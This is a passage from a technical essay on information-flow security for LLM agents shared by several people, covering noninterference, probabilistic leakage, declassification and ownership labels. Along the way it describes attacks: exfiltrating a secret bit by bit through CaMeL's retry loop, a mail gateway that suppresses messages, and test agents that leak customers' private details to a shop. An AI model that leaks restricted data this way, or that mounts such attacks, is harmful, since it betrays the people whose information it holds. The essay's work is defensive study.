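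Adding a principal to C can only reduce what the agent may do. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's example, two people each wrote one document, and each may perform one action that the other may not. If the agent reads both documents before acting, the program refuses both actions. If it reads one document and performs that author's action, then does the same for the other, both actions can succeed. But if a single action needs both documents, no order of steps makes it permissible.

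Researchers used 351 artificial cases to compare ways of recording influence, without running a language model. Checking only the person who made the request let through all 48 cases they had designed to be vulnerable. Checking everyone who might have written the material stopped all 48 but also refused 35 of 208 legitimate tasks. With authenticated records of who had actually contributed, which a real company may not have, the program stopped all 48 and refused no legitimate tasks.

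Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents privilege escalation if five assumptions hold. The program must check every relevant action, apply the rule correctly, and recheck current permissions when it carries out the action. It must also know of at least one influencing principal, and none may be unknown. Finally, its records must include everyone who influenced the model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt regard this last assumption as the most contestable. It could fail if, for example, an attacker who controls a mail gateway suppressed one message and let another through. The attacker's choice would affect what the model does, but the records would name only the author of the delivered message.

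The theorem allows several principals to influence one agent, but it does not cover agents that delegate to one another or collude. It also excludes messages, such as an email to Bob. Conflux handles these through separate rules on visibility and consent. Adding a permission to send messages would not be enough. If Alice and Carol wrote the restructuring plan and both may email Bob, the principals behind an email leaking the plan to him all have permission to send it.

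Buckley and Schroeder de Witt warn that "Authorised-read safety is not noninterference". Noninterference means that changing information an observer is not allowed to see never changes what that observer sees. A system can obey every access check and still violate noninterference, because its outputs, timing or choice of steps may depend on restricted information.

Suppose Carol asks the assistant to update the project file to match the restructuring plan. The assistant reads the plan with her permission and moves all of Bob's deadlines to before February. Bob then opens the project file, which he is allowed to read. Every read is authorised, but the new deadlines can reveal to Bob that the plan cuts his job. Bhatt and colleagues' rule would prevent this leak if the program counted everyone who can read the project file as a participant, but the assistant then couldn't use the plan at all,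 even for changes that reveal nothing. To tell whether a particular change reveals anything, we need to compare the deadlines Bob sees with those he would have seen if the plan had kept his job.

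## What does it mean to learn nothing beyond what one may see?

If Bob's deadlines would be the same whether the restructuring plan cuts his job or keeps it, he learns nothing about the plan from them. Definitions of secrecy based on such comparisons go back to the 1980s. They need some changes for LLM agents, mainly because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

### Noninterference for each principal

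Take one observer, p, and suppose for now that the assistant is deterministic, so that the same inputs always lead to the same run. Let x stand for all the inputs to a run, including the company's documents and everyone's requests. Write may(p, x) for the part of x that the policy lets p see. Write view(p, x) for p's view of the run, which includes the messages p receives, any refusals and any changes to files p can open. Noninterference for p is the condition that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

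if may(p, x) = may(p, x′), then view(p, x) = view(p, x′).

When several principals share an assistant, the condition must hold with each of them as p. What it protects depends on the principal. For Bob, the runs to compare include those that differ only in the restructuring plan. Carol may read the plan, so her condition holds it fixed and compares runs that differ in the salary file, which only Alice may open. An assistant could therefore satisfy Carol's condition while violating Bob's.

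The condition holds exactly when someone who knew only may(p, x) and how the assistant works could calculate p's whole view. One way to achieve this is to keep the plan out of the context window whenever Bob will see the result, as the participant rule does. Noninterference is less strict, because it allows the assistant to read the plan and use it for Carol, provided that nothing in Bob's view depends on it.

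*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference in a slightly different form. If one group's commands are deleted from the sequence issued by all users of a computer system, a user in another group must still see the same output. The requirement can also be limited to certain commands, such as those that write to a particular file. A policy in the paper is a list of such requirements between groups of users, so it directly covers several mutually restricted principals.

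For a deterministic system, deleting the protected commands and comparing two inputs are equivalent tests. Two command sequences that differ only in their protected commands become identical once those commands are deleted, so if deletion never changes what Bob sees, he sees the same output for both. Conversely, a sequence and its shortened version are two inputs that differ only in protected commands, so if Bob sees the same output for every such pair, deletion never changes what he sees. Here, the contents of the restructuring plan are part of the command Alice used to save the file.

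Under this definition, the company must decide which of Carol's actions Bob may learn about. If he may learn about none of them, she can never change a deadline in the project file, because he would see the change. The policy should therefore treat her own edits to that file as inputs Bob may see and the plan's contents as inputs he may not see. Her request to update the file "to match the plan" still violates noninterference, because the resulting deadlines depend on the plan. The next section covers policies that permit partial disclosure, which determine whether Carol may deliberately release that much information.

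### What Bob can rule out

We can also state the requirement in terms of what Bob knows. Suppose he knows how the assistant works and thinks the plan cuts either his job, another engineer's job, or no engineering jobs. If the assistant brings his deadlines forward only if the plan cuts his job, he can infer the cut from earlier deadlines. If his deadlines don't change, he still learns something, because only the other two possibilities remain.

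Let M(p, x) be the set of inputs that agree with x on everything p may see. Let K(p, x) be the set of inputs that would have given p the same view as x. After the run, p can't rule out anything in K(p, x), because all of it would have looked the same. The requirement is that, for every x,

M(p, x) ⊆ K(p, x).

Every possibility that p's authorised information leaves open must still be open after p has seen the view. In the example, M contains all three versions of the plan, but K contains only one or two.

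This requirement is equivalent to noninterference. An input x′ belongs to M(p, x) when may(p, x′) = may(p, x), and to K(p, x) when view(p, x′) = view(p, x). So M(p, x) lies inside K(p, x) for every x exactly when any two inputs that agree on what p may see give p the same view.

*Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2018) builds a general theory of secrecy on such knowledge sets. Their strongest notion, total secrecy, means that Bob can never rule out any state that Carol might be in. They consider this too strong for almost any real system. For instance, Bob and Carol can both open the project file, so when Bob reads a March deadline, he knows that Carol's copy contains it too. If both have clocks, he can also rule out every state in which hers shows a different time. Halpern and O'Neill therefore let the definition specify which part of Carol's information must stay secret,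 such as the contents of the plan.

The knowledge version also clarifies what counts as learning "beyond" one's authorisation. If the project file shows that Bob's only project ends in February, he might suspect the worst without any help from the assistant. The requirement doesn't count this as a leak, because information he is authorised to see already supports the suspicion. Goguen and Meseguer likewise excluded inferences from authorised information. A company that worries about such inferences has to change what it lets Bob read.

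Proving that a comparison of two runs guarantees the knowledge condition is harder when a program receives inputs one at a time and may release some information along the way. A 2018 paper claimed such a result, but the speaker announced at the conference that its proof had a significant flaw. In *Assuming You Knew*, Naumann (2026) revised the definitions and used the Rocq proof assistant to check a new proof, written with the help of an AI coding assistant. The check also exposed errors in the corrections sketched in 2018. Naumann's definitions apply to observers with different permissions, but the programs are small and deterministic, far simpler than an LLM agent.

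### Why one transcript can't show a violation

An auditor can check access control by reading the transcript of a single run and confirming that each person had the right to each operation. This does not work for noninterference. An assistant that moves Bob's deadlines to before February whatever the plan contains reveals nothing about the plan, and neither does one that never moves them. An assistant that moves them only when the plan cuts his job does leak, but each of its runs could also have come from one of the two harmless assistants. No list of forbidden transcripts could therefore exclude the leaking assistant without excluding a harmless one.

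*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such requirements. It describes a system by the set T of all its possible runs. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable runs, and a system has the property when T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable systems, each of which is a set of runs, and a system has it when T ∈ H. When runs are deterministic, a pair of runs violates noninterference if they agree on what the observer may see but give the observer different views. Many of the paper's examples have only two levels of user, public and secret. To cover several mutually restricted principals, we can treat each one in turn as the public user and everything that principal may not see as secret.

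Knowledge is also a hyperproperty. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys languages for specifying hyperproperties. *Multiplayer Games With Incomplete Information for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) explains that in one of these languages, an observer knows a fact in a run if the fact holds in every run that looks the same to that observer. So Bob knows that the plan cuts his job only if it does so in every run that would have looked the same to him. The language can also express knowledge about knowledge, for example that Carol knows Bob does not know about the plan.

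Bob sees only one run himself. He can still reach the right conclusion if he knows or guesses how the assistant would have behaved otherwise, perhaps because a colleague's deadlines did not change.

Another problem with hyperproperties is that a loose design can satisfy one while a specific program built from it does not. Clarkson and Schneider describe a design that allows a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the design satisfies a requirement that they not depend on it. A program that always outputs the secret bit fits this design but reveals the secret. Similarly, a proof that an assistant *may* suggest either a short or a long project does not protect Bob from a model that always suggests the short one when he is going to lose his job. The two-run condition for deterministic systems avoids this problem because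 removing runs from a system can't create a new pair that violates it.

### Refusals that leak

A refusal is part of an observer's view, so it must satisfy the same condition as any other message. Suppose Bob asks for help planning the spring, and the assistant declines only when the plan has his name on the list of jobs to cut. Even if the refusal contains nothing from the plan, two runs with the same project file and the same request give Bob different views when his name is on the list in only one of them. If he knows the assistant's rule, he can infer from either a refusal or a normal answer whether he is on the list.

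To prevent this, the assistant must use only may(Bob, x) to decide whether to refuse. For example, it could refuse to discuss future staffing with any engineer, whatever the plan contains. Bob would then get no help with such questions even in years when the company plans no cuts.

Goguen and Meseguer give an example that protects even a file's existence. If a file did not exist at the start and a user must see no effect of other people's work on it, the system must always tell that user that the file doesn't exist. For an LLM agent, this could mean lying to Bob. The assistant would also satisfy noninterference by replying that it can't say whether any restructuring documents exist, as long as it gives the same reply when there are none. The Copilot notice that a response could not be shared in a group chat violates noninterference if sources that Bob may not know about affect whether the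 notice appears.

Refusals by security software can leak secrets too. CaMeL, a published defence for LLM agents, tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. Its tracker runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out that whether CaMeL blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and that the loop does not track this dependence. An attacker who can trigger repeated attempts, each testing a different part of the secret, can recover all of it one bit at a time. For example, ten yes-or-no outcomes are enough to identify one salary among 1,024 possibilities.

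Silence can convey the same information as a refusal. Many definitions of noninterference are termination-insensitive, which means they allow a program to leak information by whether it finishes. Under such a definition, an assistant that hangs only when Bob is on the list may still count as secure. Garby and colleagues' theorem about agents has this limit, as a later section explains. If Bob can notice that an answer never came or took unusually long, his view should include that too.

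### When answers vary at random

Language models usually choose each piece of text at random, with some choices more likely than others, so two runs with identical inputs can give Bob different answers. A difference between two views therefore no longer proves that the plan had any influence.

One response is to require only that every view Bob could receive under one version of the plan also be possible under the others. Halpern and O'Neill call such definitions possibilistic and argue that they are too weak. Suppose the assistant suggests a short project with probability 0.99 if the plan cuts Bob's job and 0.01 if it keeps it. Bob could receive or not receive that suggestion in either case, so the requirement is met, but a single answer tells him almost for certain whether the plan cuts his job.

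A better definition compares probabilities. Let D(p, x) be the probability distribution of p's view when the inputs are x. Probabilistic noninterference requires that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

if may(p, x) = may(p, x′), then D(p, x) = D(p, x′).

In terms of knowledge, equal distributions mean that seeing a view doesn't change Bob's odds between two versions of the plan. By Bayes' rule, he should multiply his earlier odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two versions give to that view, and here the ratio is always 1. Halpern and O'Neill connect this idea to Claude Shannon's 1949 definition of secrecy for codes, under which seeing the coded message doesn't change an eavesdropper's probabilities.

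A language model with the plan in its context window is unlikely to meet this condition exactly, because even irrelevant text can shift its probabilities a little. We therefore need to measure how far apart the distributions are. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

where the sum runs over all possible views v. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no view is possible under both.

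The distance determines how well anyone could guess the secret. Suppose the secret is one bit, either "the plan cuts Bob's job" or "the plan keeps it", with even odds. Bob's best strategy is to guess whichever version makes his view more likely. He is then right with probability ½ Σ max(P(v), Q(v)). Since max(a, b) = ½(a + b + |a − b|) and each distribution adds up to 1, this equals

½(1 + TV(P, Q)).

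Now suppose the assistant suggests a short project with probability 0.6 if the plan cuts Bob's job and 0.5 if the plan keeps it. It suggests a long project with probability 0.4 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so Bob's best guess about his job is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% if he ignored the answer.

If Bob asks in five separate conversations and the answers are independent, he can count the short projects. The table gives the probability of each count.

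| Short projects in five answers | If the plan cuts Bob's job | If the plan keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.156 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.156 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.031 |

He should guess that the plan cuts his job whenever he counts at least three short projects, because that count is more likely if it does. The probability of counting at least three is 0.683 if the plan cuts his job and 0.5 if it keeps it. The distance for five answers is the difference between these probabilities, about 0.183, and his best guess is right about 59% of the time. After a hundred independent answers, it would be right about 84% of the time.

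A company that accepts a small distance for each answer therefore also has to limit the number of answers or set a limit for the whole period. These figures describe the best possible guesser, who knows the probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. A real employee would have to estimate them and would usually do worse.

### Observers who compare notes

Bob can also compare what he saw with what others saw. For a group G of principals, let may(G, x) contain everything that at least one member may see, and let view(G, x) combine its members' views. We can then apply the same definitions to the group as if it were one observer.

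In a deterministic system, noninterference for each member guarantees noninterference for the group. If two inputs agree on everything the group may see, they also agree on what each member may see, so each member's view is the same for both inputs, and so is the group's combined view. Goguen and Meseguer accordingly define noninterference for groups by checking each user's output separately.

This guarantee fails once the system makes random choices. Suppose Dana is another engineer who may not see the plan, and the assistant privately assigns her and Bob to projects. The assistant puts them on the same project if the plan closes their team, and on different ones if the team survives. In both cases, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether Bob gets a short or a long project. Bob and Dana each get either project half the time whatever the plan contains, so the total variation distance is 0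 for each of them. But when they compare assignments, the distance is 1, because matching projects mean that the team will close.

Cryptographers use the same effect deliberately when they split a secret into shares that are useless individually. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a system that stores such shares and must never output all *k* of them across its runs. A violation may involve *k* different runs, so comparing runs two at a time could miss it.

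To protect the plan from people who talk to each other, a company must therefore apply the probabilistic condition to their combined view. If several people have the same permissions, the company only needs to check the condition for all of them together, because nobody can learn more from part of a view than from the whole. A group that includes Carol may see the plan, so the condition doesn't count it as a leak if she tells Bob about it, which the assistant couldn't prevent anyway.

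### Training an agent in twin worlds

Nobody can calculate the distribution of an observer's view for a realistic LLM agent, because that would require adding up the probabilities of all the conversations it might have. But researchers can run the agent in two versions of the world and see how well a guesser tells them apart. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to measure leakage and to train an agent to leak less.

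In the main setting, an agent shops online for one user, and the shop is the observer. The user's request comes mixed with personal details that the purchase doesn't require. A language model writes a twin of each message, with the same request but different personal details. In one pair, both customers want cheap gardening gloves. One has lost a pension and has a daughter with an opioid addiction, while the other has a small side business and chronic migraines. The shop's assistant asks about the customer's health, family, work or money.

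A coin toss selects one of the two worlds, and the agent shops in it. A guesser then receives both customers' personal details and the shop's view, which includes messages, searches, viewed products and the cart, and must guess which customer the agent was serving. If the guesser is right with probability *q*, its advantage is |2*q* − 1|. The best possible guesser is right with probability ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the shop's view in the two worlds, so its advantage equals TV.

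He and colleagues first tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the guesser. The advantage was 0.56, so the guesser was right 78% of the time. Adding a privacy instruction did not reduce the advantage, which was then 0.62. A language model also judged whether each run mentioned a private detail. Among runs that passed this check, the advantage was still 0.23 without the privacy instruction and 0.29 with it. In one such run, the agent told the shop that the customer was retired and had "financial difficulties". That phrase doesn't mention the pension, but it fits the customer who lost one much better than it fits the twin.

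To train the agent, He and colleagues ran it four times in each world of a pair. They scored each run by task success minus a penalty for how strongly the shop's view pointed to the true world. The penalty was an estimate of

log P(view | true world) − log P(view | twin world),

which is the amount by which the view should change a guesser's log odds. An untrained copy of Qwen3-8B supplied the estimate. Training then made the agent's higher-scoring behaviour more likely. He and colleagues call the method TWAIN.

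They compared it with other methods in a harder version of the shop, where the agent had to talk to the shop's assistant to find a suitable product. AirGapAgent strips the user's message of details the task doesn't need before the agent acts on it. PA-DR trains the agent with a penalty for search queries that reveal private information. The table shows the results on 128 test tasks, with two models as guessers.

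| Method | Task success (%) | Advantage of Qwen3-32B (%) | Advantage of gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.6 | 80.9 | 53.9 |
| Training for task success only | 87.7 | 91.0 | 57.0 |
| AirGapAgent | 35.2 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| PA-DR | 91.2 | 86.3 | 60.0 |
| TWAIN | 83.8 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

With TWAIN, Qwen3-32B's guesses were right less than 52% of the time, down from about 90% with no defence. Training for task success alone increased the leakage. PA-DR left most of it because the agent leaked through its messages to the shop's assistant and hardly at all through its searches. An agent could also have passed the test by telling the same invented story in both worlds, but a language model that reviewed the messages found no invented circumstances.

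TWAIN worked less well when the agent had to write a message about a sensitive subject. The advantage for Qwen3-32B fell from 59.1% to 19.4%, which still means a correct guess about 60% of the time. A simpler method, a penalty for mentioning private details, also did better than the main comparison suggests. In the harder shop, it left an advantage of 50.8% after 60 training steps, but only 2.3% after 120, with task success of 95.1%. After 120 steps, TWAIN left an advantage of 6.2%, with task success of 88.3%. The twin-world penalty worked faster, but these results don't show that it ultimately produces a better agent. He et al. trained each method only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

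They also measured how much an observer could learn from repeated visits, and found that the advantage against the TWAIN agent rose from 4.5% to 9.4% over eight sessions. They prove that the distance over *n* independent sessions is at most √(2*n*h²), where h² = 1 − Σ √(P(v)Q(v)) for a single session. In Bob's example, h² is about 0.0051, which gives a limit of 0.225 for five answers. The actual distance is 0.183.

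A measured advantage is only a lower bound on leakage, because the total variation distance reflects the best possible way of guessing and any particular guesser may miss something. In the table, with no defence, gpt-oss-120b had an advantage of 53.9% and Qwen3-32B had 80.9% against the same agent, so a researcher who used only gpt-oss-120b would have greatly underestimated the leak. For TWAIN, He and colleagues also trained a guesser on the agent's own output, and its advantage was 0.2%. This makes an easily found leak less likely, but a better guesser might still find a leak. The figures are also averages over many customers, so they could hide a few whose details are easy to guess.

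He et al. prove that their penalty limits what any observer can infer, but the proof assumes exact probabilities and no upper limit on the penalty. In training, a language model estimated the probabilities, and the researchers capped the penalty to keep training stable. The theorem therefore explains why the method should work but does not certify the trained agent. The experiment also used a simulated shop with one scripted question, whereas a real observer could ask follow-up questions.

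Their test covers one user and outside observers, and it limits what each observer can learn separately. If principals share what they learn, the test would have to use their combined view. A shared company assistant would also need different twins. He and colleagues keep everything the task requires the same in both worlds, because a shop has to know what the customer wants to buy. When Carol asks the assistant to update the project file, her task may require the restructuring plan, so twins built this way would never vary it. A test of what Bob learns would need twins in which the plans differ but everything Bob may see is the same.

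## How can a policy allow part of a secret to be disclosed?

Suppose Bob asks the assistant to find an hour when Carol can meet him. Bob is not allowed to open Carol's calendar, so under noninterference what he sees must stay the same whatever the calendar contains. The assistant must then propose the same hour whether or not Carol is free, which makes it useless for arranging meetings. Noninterference also rules out telling staff their average salary, because the average changes whenever one salary does. Even a password prompt violates it, because a failed login reveals that the typed password is wrong.

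Declassification is a deliberate, permitted release of some information derived from restricted data. *Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009), a survey of ways to define it, gives examples of systems that must release some of this information to work, such as those that report average salaries or check passwords. The difficulty is permitting only the intended release.

### Questions for a release rule

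Sabelfeld and Sands sort the definitions by whether they concern what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, or when. A rule that covers only one of these can allow more disclosure than intended. In their example, a shop may release at most four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. The rule limits what the shop releases but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker who asks for different digits each time could learn a sixteen-digit number in four purchases.

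A rule for Carol's calendar could answer the four questions like this.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What? | Whether Carol is free at a given hour, but not what she is doing |
| Who? | Carol sets the rule, and Bob can't change it |
| Where? | Only a small scheduling program reads the calendar and passes on the answer |
| When? | Only after Bob has requested a meeting |

Carol might also want to limit why Bob uses the answer, for instance only to arrange meetings. No program can enforce that limit. Mittal and Thakkar (2026) point out in *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* that a mechanism observes operations and not reasons, so it can't distinguish a $50 payment that settles an invoice from one that pays a bribe. Similarly, the scheduling program can restrict which hours Bob asks about, but he may be asking only to learn when Carol's office is empty.

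### Runs that agree on what is released

To allow a release, we can weaken noninterference. Write release(p, x) for the values that the policy lets principal p learn from the restricted part of the inputs x. The new condition is that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

if may(p, x) = may(p, x′) and release(p, x) = release(p, x′), then view(p, x) = view(p, x′).

In effect, we assume that p already knows the released values and require that p learn nothing else. This condition is ordinary noninterference if the policy releases nothing, and it doesn't restrict the system at all if the policy releases everything. If the assistant's answers vary at random, the probability distributions of the views have to match, rather than the views themselves. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a version for computer programs, called delimited release, in which the programmer marks the expressions whose values may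 become public.

Suppose Bob asks to meet Carol on Tuesday at ten, and her calendar for that hour contains nothing, a medical appointment or a job interview with another company. The released value is "free" in the first case and "busy" in the other two. The assistant may therefore treat an empty hour differently from a full one, but Bob's view must be the same for the appointment and the interview. Replying "Carol is busy at ten" in both cases meets this condition. Wishing her a quick recovery only when she has the appointment violates it, as does using an apologetic tone for the appointment and a curt one for the interview.

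The company can guarantee this by having the scheduling program reduce the calendar to "free" or "busy" before the model sees it. What Bob sees then depends only on the released value and on information he is already allowed to see, so the condition holds whatever the model writes. There is no such guarantee if the model reads the full calendar and is told to mention only free and busy hours, because it may not follow the instruction.

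Delimited release compares values and does not account for how hard they are to compute. Suppose a policy releases a password's hash, which is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. If no other password has the same hash, two runs that agree on the hash also agree on the password. Sabelfeld and Sands show that a program can then print the password and still satisfy delimited release. Someone writing a release rule therefore has to consider everything that follows from the released value, even if no real observer could work it out.

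### Permitted releases that combine

Suppose the policy lets Bob see the average salary of any team with at least three members. A team of four has an average salary of 60,000. After one person leaves, the other three, whose pay has not changed, have an average of 58,000. Bob can subtract the new total (3 × 58,000 = 174,000) from the old one (4 × 60,000 = 240,000) to find that the person who left earned 66,000.

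An assistant that reports only these two averages satisfies the weakened condition. Any two sets of salaries that agree on both averages also agree on the leaver's salary, so the condition never requires the assistant to hide it. A proof that the assistant follows the policy would be valid, but the policy is flawed because it allows each average without accounting for what the two reveal together.

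To prevent this, the policy must specify which earlier releases the program considers when deciding whether to allow a new one. For averages, the program could record which groups Bob has already asked about and refuse a new average if it would let him calculate anyone's salary exactly. It would give him the first average and refuse the second. This decision depends on who belongs to each group, not on what they earn, so the refusal reveals nothing about their pay. But Bob could still estimate salaries. For example, if a team's average is barely above the legal minimum wage, he knows roughly what everyone in it earns.

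The record also has to cover everyone who might share their answers with each other. Bob could ask for the first average and Dana, the other engineer, for the second, and separate records for each of them would show nothing wrong. The company has to keep the record in a program outside the model so that it lasts from one conversation to the next.

If a rule lets an observer test whether a secret equals a guess, enough guesses reveal the whole secret, although more slowly than a direct release would. Naumann gives a password policy that refers to a counter and lets the program reveal whether a guess is right only while there have been fewer than ten guesses. He adds that even a few guesses are too many if there are few possible passwords.

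Carol's calendar needs a similar limit. Forty answers of "free" or "busy" cover a forty-hour week, and after a few such weeks Bob might notice that she is busy every Tuesday at ten, a pattern that suggests a reason even though none of the answers gave one. The policy could allow him three answers for each meeting request and limit the number of requests he makes in a month.

### What an observer may come to know

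In *Assuming You Knew*, Naumann defines how release rules limit an observer's knowledge while a program runs. The programmer inserts release assumptions, which permit an observer at a given level to learn the value of an expression at that point, sometimes only if a condition holds. The assumptions don't change what the program does. Because each one specifies a level, a programmer can release a value to Carol without releasing it to Bob.

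Consider the next event that the observer sees. Let K be the set of inputs that the observer can't rule out before the event, and K′ the set that remains afterwards. Let R contain the inputs that agree with the actual run on the observer's own inputs and on everything released so far. The step is secure if

K ∩ R ⊆ K′.

Under the release assumptions, the observer may rule out inputs outside R, but the event must not let the observer rule out any input in both K and R.

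Suppose Carol has a medical appointment on Tuesday at ten. Before the assistant replies to Bob, K = {free, appointment, interview}. The policy releases only that she is busy, so R = {appointment, interview}. If the assistant says that she is busy, K′ = {appointment, interview} and the step is secure. If it mentions a clinic, K′ = {appointment}, so Bob can rule out the interview, which the policy does not permit.

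Naumann calculates K as if the observer already knew that another visible event was coming. Bob may therefore learn from a reply that the program did not get stuck, even if that depends on a secret. The termination-insensitive definitions described earlier have the same limit.

The flaw in the 2018 version concerned R, because that version defined the release policy in terms of the events an observer had seen, while release assumptions refer to the program's internal values. Two runs can show an observer the same events but have different internal values, so the events alone don't determine what the program has released. The proof was wrong for cases where an alternative input contradicts a release assumption and should therefore lie outside R.

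Naumann fixed this by defining R from the run itself, including the program's internal state at each step. The definition tests whether an alternative input belongs to R by lining up the steps of that input's run with those of the original run. Each release assumption that applies to the observer must match the same assumption in the other run and release the same value in both.

He also changed the definition of knowledge after the AI coding assistant found a counterexample to the basic lemma that seeing another event never adds to the inputs an observer considers possible. The old definition counted an alternative run only if it showed the observer exactly the same events. The new one also counts runs that show the same events and then continue. The main theorem didn't depend on this lemma, but a definition of knowledge that violated it would be hard to trust.

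The main theorem is that a program is secure if it satisfies a stricter condition called safety, which can be checked one step at a time. Some secure programs fail the safety check, such as one that takes different branches depending on a secret but prints the same number in both.

An account based only on possibilities ignores how likely each outcome is, as one of Naumann's examples shows. A survey asks a sensitive yes-or-no question. For each respondent, a program tosses a coin and publishes the true answer if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the program tosses again and publishes the second result as the answer. The policy lets the public learn the true answer when the first toss lands heads. If both tosses are fair, the program publishes "yes" for three quarters of the people whose true answer is yes and a quarter of those whose true answer is no, so a single published answer is weak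 evidence of the true one. If the first toss nearly always landed heads, almost every published answer would be true, yet the program would still satisfy the policy. The policy therefore also needs a statistical justification, as Naumann acknowledges.

### Summaries with a limited advantage

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) measure a release by how much it helps someone tell two versions of a secret apart. Their system keeps raw sensitive data away from the agent. When a tool returns an invoice, a trusted program called the gateway stores it and gives the agent a reference and a short summary, such as the vendor, the amount and the due date. The agent plans with the summary and cites the reference when it wants to send the invoice. Another trusted program then checks the request and sends the stored document.

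The summary is the declassified part. The gateway writes it by fixed rules, without a language model. It keeps at most eight items from a list and 512 characters from a text field, and it replaces email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens.

Suppose an attacker controls the agent and tries to tell which of two versions of the data the gateway holds. For each summary *i*, let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the summaries that the two versions would produce. Ma and Schmid prove that after *m* summaries the attacker's advantage is at most

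min(1, d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m),

plus a small term for the chance of guessing a valid reference. The theorem assumes that the gateway carries no secret-dependent information from one summary to the next, so the gateway starts a new set of tokens each time.

Adding the distances gives a cautious upper bound. In the earlier example of the short and long projects, each answer had a distance of 0.1. The sum for five answers is 0.5, although the actual distance is about 0.183. After ten answers the sum is 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything because no advantage can exceed 1.

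A single free-text summary can use up the whole limit. SecureClaw's rules always give the same summary for the same input, so the distance between two versions of an input is 0 if their summaries match and 1 if they don't. Ma and Schmid tested 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive place, and the table shows some of the results.

| Where the two versions differed | Pairs | Distance |
|---|---|---|
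| Sender's email address | 10 | 0 |
| Free text within the first 512 characters | 12 | 1 |
| Free text after the first 512 characters | 8 | 0 |
| Among the first eight items of a list | 8 | 1 |
| After the eighth item of a list | 8 | 0 |

The average over all 122 pairs was 0.287, which means that 35 pairs had different summaries. Ma and Schmid warn against reading the average as a worst-case limit, because one summary with a distance of 1 makes the bound trivial. The length limit also doesn't depend on how sensitive the text is. The summary could include Bob's job if the restructuring plan named it in the first paragraph, but would cut it off if the plan named it on page three. A summary that gave only the type of file would have a distance of 0 but would be much less useful for planning.

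In one benchmark, an agent under attack and without a defence leaked protected data in 94% of 496 cases, compared with 3.2% (16 cases) for SecureClaw. Fifteen of those 16 leaks appeared in the agent's final answer. The main tests used GPT-4o mini, an old model, but the theorem does not depend on which model the agent uses.

The theorem protects stored data from a compromised agent, not from another principal such as Bob. Still, if the agent writes to Bob using only summaries and information unrelated to the secret, his advantage can't exceed the agent's, because processing a summary can't make two versions easier to tell apart. But the trusted program may also send him stored data directly if the policy allows it. To protect several principals from one another, the gateway would need separate summary rules for each reader and would have to add up the distances for everything that reaches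 that reader.

### Who can authorise a release?

Under the participant rule described earlier, Alice could consent to using the restructuring plan in a reply to Bob, even though the plan belongs to the company. Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov's decentralised label model separates the right to read data from the right to release it. A label lists one or more owners and the readers each owner permits. In Sabelfeld and Sands's summary of the model, a release is safe if the owner recorded in the label performs it. The plan's label would name the company as owner and Alice and Carol as readers, so Alice could read the plan but could not add Bob as a reader.

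When a program combines data from several owners, the result keeps all their restrictions, so only people whom every owner permits may read it. For example, if Alice and Carol have each kept their calendar private, then under this rule Bob may not learn an hour when both are free.

| Step | Readers Alice permits | Readers Carol permits | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | Alice | Carol | Nobody |
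| Alice adds Bob | Alice, Bob | Carol | Nobody |
| Carol also adds Bob | Alice, Bob | Carol, Bob | Bob |

Alice's consent isn't enough to disclose the common hour, because the hour also reveals something about Carol's calendar. For the same reason, Alice can't read the result herself until Carol adds her as a reader.

*An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference* (Ren, Acay and Myers, 2025) applies the same principle in a newer label system. In its example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. The answer depends on both secret amounts, so the program must explicitly declassify it before showing it to either person.

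Asking every owner for permission each time would be impractical for a company-wide salary average. Ren and colleagues let one principal delegate authority to another, but delegating confidentiality lets the second principal see everything the first can. That may suit a payroll officer who already knows the salaries, but it would be too broad for a colleague who only needs to approve averages.

An owner's authority also doesn't stop other people from influencing what the program releases. In the card example, the shop may be entitled to release four digits, but the attacker chooses which ones. Robust declassification requires that an attacker who can interfere with the system learn no more about the secrets than one who only watches. To enforce it, Ren and colleagues require declassified data to be at least as trusted as it is secret.

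Applied strictly, this requirement would block the calendar lookup, because Bob chooses the hour. The policy would have to explicitly allow him to choose it, within limits such as working hours in the next two weeks. With an LLM agent, Bob can have more influence because his email is in the context window when the model decides what to request. If Carol approves only the finished message, his email may already have shaped it, as in the attack that hid a revenue figure in a meeting date.

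Requiring the owners' consent doesn't prevent the problem with the salary averages either. The first average uses four people's salaries, so its label lists all four as owners, and each of them can refuse to release it. The second average uses only the salaries of the three who remain, so they can release it without asking the person who left. Together, the two averages reveal that she earned 66,000. To protect her, the rule that allows the first average to be released would also have to restrict later averages that don't include her salary.

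## How can the written rules be checked for mistakes?

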